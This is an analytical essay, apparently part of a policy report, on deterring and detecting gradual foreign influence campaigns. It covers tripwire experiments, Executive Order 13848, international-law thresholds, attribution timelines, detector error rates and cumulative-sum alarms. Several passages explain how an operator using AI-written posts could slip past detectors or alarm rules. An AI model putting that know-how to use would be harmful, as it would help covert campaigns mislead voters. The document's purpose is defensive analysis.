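The first two experiments, which Reiter and Poast describe, measured anger at a leader who backed down rather than support for war. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), by Musgrave and Ward, tested the theory more directly in two experiments. It found a modest increase in support for war, which seemed to come more from a desire for revenge than from concern about America's reputation. This matters because Schelling relied on both motives, and a leader can calm a desire for revenge. Reiter and Poast cite Rachel Stein's finding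 that vengeful publics do not push reluctant leaders into war over slight provocations, although leaders can use the desire for revenge to build support.

An earlier experiment tested whether the mere presence of American troops increases support for intervention. Respondents read about a country under attack, and the researchers varied several features at once, including the number of American troops there. Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* reports that respondents were only about three percentage points more likely to support intervention when tens of thousands of American troops were in the country than when there were none. A few thousand troops had about the same effect, according to a repost by Hot Air (2018), while an alliance treaty or approval by the UN Security Council added about five points. The troops in these scenarios could easily have become involved,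 but nobody had attacked them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how casualties would affect support.

These surveys all measured reactions to invented events. The deaths of real soldiers with grieving families might provoke much more anger than a paragraph in a survey, although the episodes of 1941, 1983 and 1993 suggest that this is far from certain. The surveys also don't measure what the attacker believes, and an attacker who overestimates American anger can still be deterred. Even so, the surveys are a reason to assume a small w, especially when a leader wants to avoid war.

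### What could take the place of troops?

A garrison in Estonia may discourage a Russian invasion, but it does not block a covert influence campaign, because an operator can open a false account without going near the troops. RAND observed in a report on American forces in Europe that researchers have paid much less attention to deterring political subversion and similar hostile measures than to deterring armed conflict.

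An attack on a garrison reveals that someone has crossed the line, usually shows who did it, and puts pressure on the government to respond. A rule that requires a response provides only the pressure. Officials still have to discover the campaign and trace it to a state before the rule has any effect.

The best-known attempt at such a rule is Executive Order 13848, which President Trump signed in September 2018, two months before the US midterm elections. It sets out a sequence of steps.

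1. Within 45 days of the end of a federal election, the Director of National Intelligence assesses whether a foreign government, or anyone acting for one, tried to interfere.
2. Within 45 days of receiving that assessment, the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security report on whether any interference materially affected election infrastructure, such as voter databases and counting equipment, or the infrastructure of campaigns and parties.
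3. The Treasury Secretary reviews both documents, consults other departments and imposes "all appropriate sanctions" on those responsible. These block their property in the United States. The order also suspends their entry into the country.
4. The Secretaries of State and the Treasury advise the president on whether to go further. They can propose measures against the largest companies of the country responsible, including at least one each from finance, defense, energy, technology and transportation.

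The order defines interference to include any covert or deceptive act by a foreign government that aims to influence an election or undermine confidence in it, with no minimum scale. In the invented port case, the forged videos and false polling dates would qualify, and so would the false accounts if they were meant to influence the vote. But the second report examines only effects on infrastructure, so it could find no material harm from a forged video that reached millions of voters without affecting any campaign or election office computers.

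Officials gave different accounts of how automatic the order was. The White House's *Statement from the President* promised that the order "ensures a quick, forceful, and proportionate response". According to Good Morning America (2018), Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said sanctions would follow if the Justice and Homeland Security departments agreed that interference had occurred. But The World (2018) reported that those departments would determine whether action was required and that State and Treasury would choose the sanctions.

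The text of the order supports the less automatic reading. It sets deadlines only for the two reports. The Treasury Secretary has no deadline for deciding who took part and which sanctions are "appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. So although the intelligence director starts the process, the Treasury Secretary decides whether anyone is punished.

The order's first year showed how much this discretion mattered. FAS's *Election “Emergency” Order Again Yields No Culprits* (2019) quotes an August 2019 report in which the Treasury told Congress, nine months after the midterms, that the government had sanctioned nobody under the order. The Treasury first used the order at the end of September 2019, against Russians who had tried to influence those midterms. In October 2020 it sanctioned Iranian organizations shortly before a presidential election, without waiting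 for the post-election assessment. It acted against Russian and Iranian organizations on the last day of 2024, eight weeks after that year's election. This uneven timing suggests that officials treated the order mainly as a source of legal authority.

The order is still in force. The national emergency behind it lapses unless the president renews it every year, and *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Foreign Interference* (2026), a White House notice dated August 31, extended it for a year beyond September 12, 2026. The intelligence assessment of the 2026 midterms is due by December 18, counting from election day on November 3. If the assessment takes all the time allowed, the second report is due on February 1, 2027.

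### Stricter and looser rules

The DETER Act, a bill that Senators Marco Rubio and Chris Van Hollen introduced in January 2018, would have left the president less discretion. If the Director of National Intelligence found that Russia had interfered in a federal election, the president would have had to sanction major parts of the Russian economy, including banks and energy companies, within a fixed time. Congress did not pass the bill then or after the senators reintroduced it in 2019.

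The European Union has no automatic equivalent. In October 2024 it adopted a sanctions framework for Russia's destabilizing activities, which covers election interference and information manipulation. Member states must agree unanimously on each person or organization they add to the sanctions list, and no election or finding sets a deadline for them to act.

| Rule | Who decides that interference occurred | What must follow | Main discretion left | Legal status |
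|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13848 | The Director of National Intelligence; the Treasury decides who was responsible | Two reports | Whether, when and whom to sanction | In force until September 2027 unless the president ends or renews it |
| DETER Act | The Director of National Intelligence | Broad sanctions on Russia | The finding itself | A bill that Congress did not pass |
| EU framework of 2024 | All member states together | Nothing automatic | Every listing | Lapses unless member states renew it |

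### Why waiving the response has to be costly

An automatic rule changes an attacker's expectations only if the defender would lose something by ignoring it. Governments write their own rules and can usually suspend them. If an official can quietly decide that no sanctions are appropriate, w is close to zero and the defender lets the small step pass, as in the original model.

Political scientists distinguish between tying one's hands, which makes backing down more damaging later, and sinking costs, which means giving something up now to show seriousness. An executive order does little of either. A legislature could tie a government's hands more firmly by requiring it to publish the intelligence finding and by making sanctions start on a set date unless lawmakers vote to stop them. Any politician who wanted to prevent the sanctions would then have to do so openly.

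A milder response can also make a threat easier to believe. In the ten-step example, the defender would answer an isolated step only if w exceeded 5. If the response cost the defender 1.5 instead of 6 and were just as likely to reverse the step, w would only have to exceed 0.5. A rule that freezes the assets of a few contractors is therefore easier to believe than one that cuts off a major bank. But a mild response may be less likely to reverse the step, and the attacker may not mind it much.

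Election interference is also a problem because the winner may be the person who decides whether to punish it. After the US presidential election of November 5, 2024, the two stages of Executive Order 13848 could have run until February 3, 2025, two weeks after the new president took office. In the port case, the government that the campaign helped into power would have little desire to publish a finding about that help. A rule could reduce this problem by giving the decision to an independent body or requiring a finding before the transfer of power, but a shorter deadline would leave investigators less time to be sure.

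### The dangers of an automatic response

A rule that is hard to waive is also hard to stop when it is triggered by mistake. Investigators may mistake ordinary citizens for a foreign network or blame the wrong government, and even an accurate detection system can produce many false alarms if real campaigns are rare. The rule therefore needs a way to correct mistakes, but an official who can cancel sanctions when the evidence is weak can also claim it is weak to avoid a quarrel.

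A government may also raise the alarm for its own purposes. Executive Order 13848 and its 2024 renewal notice in the Federal Register both stated that there was no evidence of a foreign power altering the outcome of an American election. The 2026 notice omits that statement without explanation. *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that senior Democrats had prepared for the possibility that President Trump would allege foreign interference in the midterms. Herman's *Despite President Trump’s Claims of Foreign Election Interference* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, argued that the Constitution does not let a president take control of elections by declaring an emergency. The order provides for sanctions and gives the president no authority over how states hold their votes. But a formal finding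 of interference could still help a losing side dispute a result, as Romania's experience suggests.

Automatic rules also give third parties a reason to stage a provocation. A country that would benefit from a quarrel between two others could imitate the methods of one to trigger sanctions against it, and a domestic group could do the same to discredit an opponent. An armored attack on a garrison is nearly impossible to fake, but an online campaign is easier to imitate because commercial networks already promote both Russian and Chinese material. A rule could require evidence that is harder to fake than online posts, such as payments or intercepted orders, but the response would then be slower and less automatic.

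Even when a rule works as intended, an attacker can learn from it where to stop. Executive Order 13848 requires an assessment only of elections for federal office, while information about state and local elections "may be included". A foreign government could target a governor's race, or a vote in Congress between elections, without triggering the mandatory process. Altman's work on Berlin suggests that a determined rival will look for such gaps.

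A defender could remove the safe stopping point by making its response partly random. Suppose a rule required sanctions once investigators traced 500 false accounts to a state. An operator could safely run 499. If each traced account instead carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering sanctions, 100 traced accounts would carry a risk of about 10 percent, and 499 a risk of about 39 percent. Each extra account would add to the risk, and the defender would not need to decide which one was too many. But a government would find it hard to explain to its allies or a court why a random draw had led it to punish one campaign and spare a larger one.

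## Can international law add small acts together?

In principle, international law can treat a series of small attacks as a single large attack and let the victim respond to the whole series. But lawyers developed this idea for border raids and similar violence, and an influence campaign that kills nobody involves no armed force to add up. The law may be more useful for less serious acts, where governments respond without force.

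### Five levels of hostile act

International lawyers rank hostile acts by gravity, and a victim may do more in response to worse acts. At each level in the table, the victim may also use the responses listed at the levels above it.

| Level | What it takes | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly act | Hostile conduct that breaks no rule | Retorsion: unfriendly but lawful replies, such as expelling diplomats |
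| Breach of sovereignty | Disputed | Countermeasures, if the rule exists |
| Prohibited intervention | Coercion over a matter the victim may decide for itself | Countermeasures |
| Use of force | Effects like those of conventional weapons | Countermeasures, still without force |
| Armed attack | The gravest uses of force, judged by scale and effects | Necessary and proportionate force in self-defense, with allies' help if the victim asks |

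A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but is allowed in response to another state's unlawful act. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) sets out the usual limits. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, must be proportionate to the injury, and must not involve force.

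Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it violates sovereignty. France considers any effects that another state produces on French territory by digital means a breach of sovereignty, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of France (2019)*. Britain accepts sovereignty as a general principle but denies that it creates a separate rule for cyber operations. France could therefore consider a network of false accounts unlawful while Britain considered the same network merely unfriendly. It is also unclear how small an effect the French rule covers. Just Security's *France’s Major Statement on International Law and Cyber* raises the question of whether it would cover an operation that only slowed a computer system down.

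Delerue concluded in *The Threshold of Cyber Warfare* (2020) that the vast majority of cyber operations fall below the two gravest thresholds, force and armed attack. France would expect an armed attack by cyber means to cause substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage.

### What counts as coercion

The modern rule on intervention comes largely from *Nicaragua v. United States*, a 1986 decision by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. The United States had mined Nicaraguan waters and supported the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that a state may not use coercion to influence matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. It called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention. American support for the contras met this test,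 and even funding them counted as intervention, though not as a use of force.

Covert persuasion fits this rule badly because it works by deception. If a forged video leads a voter to abandon a candidate, nobody has forced the voter. The state still holds its election and cannot point to a decision it made under pressure.

Whether the rule can cover such a campaign depends on how broadly one reads "coercion". Read narrowly, it means compelling a state to take a specific action or preventing it from taking one. The Tallinn Manual, a widely used guide to the law on cyber operations, defines it in roughly this way. This reading would cover Canada's example, quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Prohibition of intervention*, of an attack on a gas pipeline that compels a state to change its position in energy negotiations.

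In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech, Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, argued for a broader reading, under which an operation can be coercive if it deprives a state of control over matters it may decide freely. This holds even if nobody can identify a particular act that the state took or abandoned as a result. France's wording is broader still and does not mention coercion. Under it, interference that "causes or may cause harm" to the country's political, economic, social or cultural system may be a prohibited intervention.

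But even Braverman's examples of election interference, such as tampering with vote-counting systems or making voter registration fail, involved the machinery of elections rather than voters' opinions. She also distinguished coercion from the legitimate "influencing activities" that states carry out all the time. Governments have a reason to be cautious, because a ban on misleading foreign voters might cover some of their own broadcasts.

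False voting instructions come closer to Braverman's examples than forged videos do. If enough people go to the polls on the wrong day, the effect is much like that of a broken registration system. Attacks on government computers are even easier to classify. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) judged that a ransomware attack on Costa Rica was probably a prohibited intervention if a state was responsible.

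### The accumulation of events

Under the accumulation of events doctrine, linked smaller attacks may together count as one armed attack. Its German name, *Nadelstichtaktik*, means needle-prick tactics. Israel used this reasoning at the United Nations to defend its raids on neighboring countries from which guerrillas had repeatedly attacked it. The Security Council usually condemned the raids as reprisals.

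The International Court of Justice has discussed adding small attacks together in several cases without adopting or rejecting the idea. In the Nicaragua case, the United States said it was defending Nicaragua's neighbors. The court found Nicaragua responsible for some incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica, but had too little information to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. The word "collectively" suggests that the court thought small attacks might add up. The court rejected the American defense mainly because the neighbors had not behaved like victims of an armed attack or asked for help in time.

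Nicaragua made a similar argument against the United States, which had ended economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful individually but argued that they "add up to a systematic violation" of the rule against intervention. The court disagreed in a single sentence, with almost no reasoning. Its finding suggests that other governments may also struggle to show that a series of lawful but hostile acts is unlawful as a whole.

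The *Oil Platforms* case tested the doctrine more fully. American forces attacked Iranian platforms in October 1987, after a missile hit the tanker Sea Isle City. The United States cited that missile, several mines and alleged gunfire at its helicopters as a series of Iranian attacks. The International Court of Justice (2003) assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was responsible for all of them and still found no armed attack, "even taken cumulatively". One of the ships did not fly the American flag, there was no persuasive evidence of the gunfire, and nobody had shown that Iran aimed the missile or the mines specifically at the United States.

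Rebels based in the Democratic Republic of the Congo attacked Uganda, which then sent its army deep into Congolese territory and claimed self-defense. The International Court of Justice (2005) rejected that claim for a different reason. It said that even if the rebel attacks were counted together, there was no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in them.

As these cases suggest, attacks can be added together only if they have a common author, or several authors acting together, because a state should not be held responsible for what unrelated actors did. The attacks also need a common purpose. In the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), Paul Ducheine, a military lawyer at the NATO Defense College, quotes a legal handbook that describes "smaller related armed incidents" sharing the aim of destabilizing the victim or extracting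 political concessions. Both aims are typical of influence campaigns, but the word "armed" is an obstacle because even a thousand deceptive posts involve no armed force.

### What NATO, France and Britain have said

At its 2016 Warsaw summit, NATO declared that it could invoke Article 5 over hybrid warfare, which mixes military and civilian, open and covert methods. Under Article 5, members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The declaration left the main responsibility for responding with the country under attack.

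In June 2021, NATO leaders agreed that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack. According to Defense One's *When Does a ‘Cyber Attack’ Demand Retaliation?*, NATO's press office said the alliance chose the word "cumulative" deliberately, because several minor incidents by the same attacker can do as much harm as one destructive attack.

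The statement does not define what counts toward the total or over what period. The period can determine whether the total ever reaches the threshold for an armed attack. Suppose that threshold is 100 units of harm and an attacker causes 4 units a month. If the allies count only the last 12 months, the total never exceeds 48. If they count everything, it reaches 100 in the 25th month, but by then much of the harm is old, and using force looks more like punishment than defense.

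France applies the doctrine to armed attacks. It holds that cyberattacks that are individually too small may qualify if their combined effects are grave enough, or if they accompany a physical armed attack and come from the same source or from several acting in concert. Opinio Juris' *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) reports that France defends this view by noting that the court did not rule the theory out in *Oil Platforms*. This is weak support, since the court left the question open.

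Defense One counts Britain as another supporter, but the British statement makes a more modest claim. In a passage about countermeasures, it says that a wider pattern of cyber activities might together be "an internationally wrongful act". The reason is that a countermeasure is meant to make a state stop breaking the law, but a cyber operation may be over in minutes, leaving nothing to stop. If the operations form one continuing wrong, the victim can respond between them. This version requires no armed force, so it fits influence campaigns better.

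Governments have made little use of either version. As of 2022, Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, knew of no state that had called a cyberattack, or a series of them, an armed attack. After NATO's 2021 summit, several allies blamed China for the compromise of Microsoft Exchange email servers. NATO expressed solidarity with those affected and called on all states to act responsibly.

### Ducheine's three incidents

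In August 2026 Ducheine explored how far NATO could stretch the doctrine, using three imagined incidents on one day in December 2031.

- A corrupted Apple software update disables payment systems that more than a third of Europeans use. AI-generated posts stir up anger, and within 48 hours rioters loot and burn hundreds of shops and EU offices.
- Ransomware shuts down a European rail network's safety system, stranding passengers across the continent. One train collides with another, killing several people.
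- Sabotage cuts off power and heating in Stockholm. A backup link to Denmark also fails, and part of Denmark loses power.

In the scenario, investigators trace the software update to Belarusian internet addresses and the ransomware to a Chechen hacking group with ties to Russian intelligence. Swedish police arrest three saboteurs with Russian and Belarusian diplomatic papers. Each incident alone would probably not be an armed attack, but NATO's council treats them together as one armed attack and authorizes force.

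To make that decision, the council must combine effects, victims and perpetrators. Existing doctrine already allows it to add up the effects. It can combine the victims because NATO members already treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and it can combine the perpetrators if they share a goal or belong to a coordinated campaign. Ducheine compares this to the Cold War, when NATO would probably have held every Warsaw Pact member responsible if troops from two of them had crossed into West Germany on the pact's behalf.

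Combining the effects of small acts has the most support in existing law. It is harder to justify combining harm to different victims, because NATO's Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all but does not say that lesser harm to several members adds up to an armed attack. The Nicaragua judgment also requires a victim to declare that it has suffered an armed attack and to ask for help. If Sweden and Denmark had each suffered less than an armed attack, neither could make that declaration based on its own losses.

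The Warsaw Pact comparison also makes the argument for combining acts by different actors look stronger than it is. The pact was a declared alliance, whereas the links between a hacking group, a set of internet addresses and three saboteurs would be in dispute. Ducheine accepts that such links may be hard to establish and that gathering reliable evidence often takes a long time, but in the scenario the council reaches its final decision within five days. The International Court of Justice has set a high standard for such evidence. In *Oil Platforms*, investigators had found mines with Iranian serial numbers near where another mine damaged an American warship. The court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" evidence that Iran had laid that mine.

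### Does the port case reach any threshold?

The invented port case is not an armed attack, even under Ducheine's proposal. Its five steps cause no deaths or physical damage, so their combined effect is a serious political loss but is not comparable to that of a military operation. France accepts that a cyber operation without physical effects could be a use of force, but its examples are breaking into military systems and financing or training hackers, which are very different from running fake newspapers. If the protests after the vote turned deadly, the smaller state could point to the riots in Ducheine's scenario, but it would have to show that the foreign campaign caused the deaths rather than local anger over the election.

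Prohibited intervention is a more realistic claim if the smaller state can prove who ran the campaign. The false accounts and imitation newspapers would probably not qualify by themselves. On the British view they are merely unfriendly, while France might consider them a breach of sovereignty. The forged videos could qualify if coercion is read broadly. The false voting instructions are more likely to qualify, because they interfere with the state's ability to hold a proper election.

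The ambassador's demand in the fifth step could meet even the narrow test. Foreign policy is one of the matters the court said a state must be free to decide, and the ambassador is pressing for a specific decision about the port while hinting at worse unrest. If the large state runs the campaign feeding the unrest, the hint looks much more like a threat, even though the ambassador could call it a prediction. The demand also shows what the earlier steps were for, so the smaller state could argue that all five form a single coercive campaign, along the lines of the British statement.

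The Nicaragua judgment counts against that argument because it did not add up the American economic measures. The smaller state could reply that a country is normally free to choose its trading partners but has no comparable right to forge evidence or mislead another country's voters about the date of an election. The distinction seems reasonable, but no international court has tested it on a campaign like this one. The argument is also strongest only after the ambassador's demand. By then the election is over, and the government entitled to complain may owe its position to the campaign.

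### Objections to adding up to an armed attack

The most obvious danger of the doctrine is that it lowers the bar for war. The court separates armed attacks from lesser uses of force and from "a mere frontier incident" so that small clashes don't justify large ones. If enough incidents can be added together, almost any long rivalry could eventually justify a war. NATO's press office denied that the 2021 wording lowers the threshold, saying that there was no clearly defined threshold before and that the allies decide each case separately. This is not very reassuring, because allies can apply an undefined threshold loosely. A better reply is that a state is no better off suffering a given amount of violence in ten parts than all at once, so a law that ignored the total would reward attackers for dividing up their attacks.

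The doctrine is also hard to reconcile with the rules on necessity and proportionality. Self-defense must be necessary to stop an attack, but a small incident may be over before the victim responds. In the Nicaragua case, the court found the American measures unnecessary partly because they began months after El Salvador had beaten back the rebels' main offensive. Supporters can answer that a pattern of attacks makes another one likely, so the danger continues between incidents. The United States argued in *Oil Platforms* that the pattern of Iranian attacks reinforced the need to act.

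One question is whether a response must be proportionate to the latest incident or to the whole series. In the Congo case, the court compared Uganda's conduct with the "series of transborder attacks", which gives some support to counting the whole series. It still thought that capturing airports and towns hundreds of kilometers from the border was disproportionate.

Other states could turn the doctrine against the governments that promote it. Britain's National Cyber Force conducts offensive operations, and a rival could claim that these, together with sanctions and support for opposition groups, form one campaign to destabilize it. Defenders of the doctrine would reply that lawful sanctions don't count and that the acts must involve force. The court also insisted in *Oil Platforms* that necessity is a strict, objective test that leaves a government no discretion. But governments judge their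 own cases first, and the court ruled 16 years after the first American attack on the platforms.

Even a careful version of the doctrine may not deter a state that rejects it. According to EU Cyber Direct, China accepts that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace but has been reluctant to say how the law on self-defense works there.

### Responses short of force

A government that cannot prove a prohibited intervention can still respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful measures. Braverman stressed that retorsion is available whether or not the hostile act was unlawful, and listed economic sanctions, restrictions on movement and exclusion from international groups. Allies can take such measures together. The law therefore rarely prevents a mild response to a small act. The smaller state in the port case could expel diplomats over the false accounts alone, if it was willing to face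 the consequences.

The smaller state can take countermeasures once it can show that the large state acted unlawfully. The response need not resemble the original wrong, so the smaller state could, for example, suspend the large state's rights under an aviation treaty. Britain says a victim does not always have to give warning, since a warning could ruin a covert response. However, in a 2021 statement quoted by the Cyber Law Toolkit, Brazil questioned whether the standard rules on countermeasures had become binding custom.

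A small country may gain little from acting alone against a large one. Collective countermeasures would let its allies break their own obligations toward the attacker on its behalf. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that the acts alleged against Nicaragua could have justified countermeasures only by the states they harmed, not by the United States. The court was most concerned with intervention by force, and lawyers still disagree about milder measures. France says that international law does not authorize collective countermeasures. Braverman was more open to them. She noted that some countries cannot respond effectively alone, and said that states could consider how the law might accommodate their calls for help.

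The dispute over sovereignty affects this question too. Suppose an ally wanted to disable the servers on the large state's territory that run the false accounts. On the French view, that would probably breach the large state's sovereignty, and the ally could not excuse it as a collective countermeasure. On the British view, the operation might break no rule if it was not coercive, so the ally would need no excuse. But by the same reasoning, the large state's covert operations might also be lawful if they were not coercive.

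## How can a slow campaign be detected and traced to a state?

A government facing a slow campaign must recognize that scattered incidents belong together and then work out which state is behind them. Diaz, in *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, a 2026 crisis playbook from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats these as separate problems that analysts must solve in that order. Any one incident can pass for a crime, an accident or a coincidence, and the pattern often becomes visible only in retrospect. Once analysts see it, they still have to find out whether a state directed the acts or criminals and opportunists acted on their own.

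The playbook covers cut cables, arson, assassination plots and drone flights. Diaz leaves out disinformation without physical consequences because governments respond to it with different tools and legal powers. Influence campaigns raise the same two problems and are probably harder to recognize, since the owner of a cut cable at least knows that something has happened.

### How the time to respond runs out

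Under Diaz's timetable, a government has 72 hours to gather facts and search the previous one to two years for related incidents. It then has until day 30 to make the case for attribution and weigh its options. In the invented port case, suppose the forged videos appear 42 days before the election and the smaller state takes two weeks to connect them with the false accounts. If attribution takes another 30 days, the government names the culprit two days after the election. Diaz adds that the attacker may take the government's silence in the meantime as acceptance.

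Attribution can be much faster when it starts from a single attack with physical evidence. Britain publicly blamed Russia nine days after the 2018 poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, where scientists could identify the nerve agent, and more than 25 countries joined in expelling Russian officials. Investigators have no such starting point when a campaign consists of several hundred accounts that post about football and rents.

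Governments also divide the evidence among offices that rarely share it. Csernatoni and Wanless (2026), in *Assessing Information Ecosystems*, found that many European governments have set up units for hybrid threats, but most of these lack the authority and capacity to coordinate other departments. In the port case, the election office might know about the false polling dates, the police about the bribery videos and a media regulator about the imitation newspapers. They also say analysts should separate hostile action from fragile infrastructure and from a democracy's own dysfunction. An unpopular port agreement could produce thousands of angry posts without any foreign help.

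The EEAS can record a pattern of incidents before anyone knows who is responsible. It groups related incidents with a common objective into a campaign, then assigns one or more campaigns to an "Information Manipulation Set", a collection of tools, methods and resources that analysts presume to have a single author, who may be unknown. A government can use this label to warn the public or social media companies months before it is ready to accuse a state.

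### What investigators look for

Several kinds of evidence can tie accounts and websites together, and AI agents weaken some much more than others.

| Evidence | What may link the accounts or websites | Likely effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Identical or nearly identical posts | Weakens it most, since every post can be different |
| Timing | Posts that appear within minutes of each other | Weakens it if the software staggers posts |
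| Infrastructure | Shared links, web domains, servers or account suppliers | Agents can drop shared links, but still need accounts and hosting |
| Behavior | Accounts that keep supporting one another | Weakens it somewhat, though the accounts must still work together |
| Payments | Common buyers, contractors or recruits | Changes it little, although a smaller staff leaves fewer payments |
| AI providers' logs | Requests for personas, automation code or work reports | Creates this evidence, unless the operator runs a model privately |

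*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested the first three directly. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. Investigators seldom know for certain which accounts on a real platform belong to one operation, so the researchers inserted campaigns written by a language model into this collection and checked which detection methods found them.

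Methods that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, dropped the links or spread out its posts. A method that compares the meaning of messages still found loud campaigns, even across languages, but it missed the quiet kind that a patient operator would presumably choose. It also raised more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others, so a government that trusted it could mistake one side of a domestic argument for a foreign operation.

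Close timing can also be innocent, because genuine channels often repeat each other quickly during a crisis. In the same Telegram data, half of all forwards came within about two hours of the original post and a tenth within roughly two minutes.

Reading individual posts more carefully is unlikely to expose a slow campaign. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that people recognize AI-written text only 50 to 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and that detection software is unreliable on short texts. In the paper's simulated debates, adding 80 AI agents raised the share of participants against a proposition by 12.5 percent on abortion and 33.2 percent on capitalism. Each message looked ordinary, and only the overall shift revealed the agents' influence. In a real country, many other things also shift opinion, so a similar shift would be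 weak evidence of a campaign.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia therefore advise defenders to look for coordination and patterns of behavior instead of linguistic markers. This may also work against AI agents. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that autonomous agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control, so they may leave similar traces. That ability also makes it harder to tell from the pattern alone whether people are giving the orders. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) suggests looking for human editing, shared templates and changes in who does what after a platform deletes accounts.

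Payments and AI providers' logs can link an operation to people as well as to other accounts. Diaz recommends that treasuries share financial intelligence with allies to trace money going to proxies, the people or groups who act on a state's behalf. OpenAI inferred the scale of one Chinese operation from work reports that a user asked ChatGPT to edit. But a payment may lead only to a commercial contractor, and a provider's logs cover only its own products, so investigators would usually need to combine several kinds of evidence.

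### Why a good detector can flag mostly innocent accounts

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because hostile accounts are usually rare. Suppose 5,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are hostile, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 4,750 hostile accounts and 9,950 others, so about 68 percent of the flagged accounts would not be hostile.

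- It correctly flags 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750 hostile accounts.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 995,000 = 9,950 innocent ones.
- Of the 14,700 accounts it flags, about 32 percent are hostile.

If there were only 500 hostile accounts, fewer than 5 percent of the flagged accounts would be hostile. A small, quiet campaign therefore gives investigators less to find and makes each flag less likely to be correct.

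A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If investigators ran the 14,700 flagged accounts through such a test with the same error rates, it would flag about 4,510 hostile accounts and 100 innocent ones, so nearly 98 percent of the accounts flagged twice would be hostile. Two tests that both rely on wording would not be independent, because a real person who copies slogans could be flagged by both. It would be better to combine a test of wording with a check of payment records.

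Published detection scores can also mislead. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) tested whether language models could spot automated accounts after seeing a few examples. On TwiBot-20, a standard test set, about 73 percent of the accounts flagged were bots, and the method found 62 percent of all the bots. Its accuracy was 67 percent. These figures imply that more than half of the test accounts were bots and that the method wrongly flagged about 27 percent of the genuine ones. At those rates, only about 1 percent of its flags would be correct on the platform with 5,000 hostile accounts in a million. BotBuster, a dedicated bot detector, did better on all three of the paper's test sets.

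Researchers can also inflate a detector's score by choosing its training and test accounts at random from the same data. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends training detectors on past elections and testing them on current discussion, because detectors often fail as false personas change. Simulations can't safely replace real data in these tests. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted their campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, where every method failed because the simulated background messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones.

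These error rates matter most when deciding what to do with a flagged account. An analyst can reasonably spend ten minutes on an account with a 32 percent chance of being hostile. But a platform that deleted all 14,700 flagged accounts would silence nearly 10,000 innocent people, and if a government announced that it had found 14,700 foreign agents, its opponents could easily refute the claim.

### Adding up small changes

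A security service that judges each week on its own can miss a steady rise. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total. *Cumulative Sum Control Charts*, a JMP software manual, explains that factories use the test to detect small, lasting changes in their products, which charts with a single limit are poor at finding.

Suppose a service normally records 10 incidents a week. Each week it takes the new count, subtracts the baseline of 10 and an allowance of 2, and adds the result to a total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 10. If x is this week's count, then

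new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + x − 12).

If the weekly count rises from 10 to a steady 14, the total goes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and the alarm sounds in the fifth week. A rule that reacts only to 20 incidents in a week would never trigger. The allowance keeps minor variation from adding up. It works best at half the rise the service wants to catch, according to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean. Here the rise is 4, so the allowance is 2.

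The example ignores random variation in the counts. If incidents were independent random events averaging 10 a week, the cumulative test would raise a false alarm about once every three years. That seems tolerable for one series, but a service that watched 50 separate series would get about 16 false alarms a year. Random variation also means that the weekly limit could eventually detect the increase. At an average of 14 a week, the count would reach 20 in some week by chance after about 13 weeks, compared with five or six weeks for the cumulative test. Real incidents also cluster around elections and news events, which would make false alarms more common than estimated here.

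An operator who knows the rule can evade it by keeping incidents at a steady 12 a week. The total then stays at zero, although the operator adds 104 incidents over a year. If the service cut its allowance to 1, it would catch this rise in the tenth week, but random variation would cause a false alarm about once a year.

The operator can also exploit a moving baseline, as in the earlier example of false accounts that grew by 40 percent a year. Suppose the service recalculates its baseline every three months from the latest counts. The operator causes 12 incidents a week until the baseline becomes 12, then 14 until it becomes 14, and keeps adding two each quarter. By the fifth quarter there are 20 incidents a week, twice the original number, and no alarm has sounded. If the service had kept a second total against the original baseline of 10, it would have raised the alarm in the fifth week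 of the second quarter. As with the false accounts, though, better detection could also set off that alarm by raising the count without any increase in actual incidents.

In practice the operator may not know the baseline or which of its acts the service has counted, so the service has good reason to keep both secret. But a rule that nobody outside the service knows about cannot deter anyone. The cumulative test also includes only acts that someone has noticed. Vonk and colleagues observe that much hybrid activity goes undetected, which makes it hard to know whether any countermeasure works.

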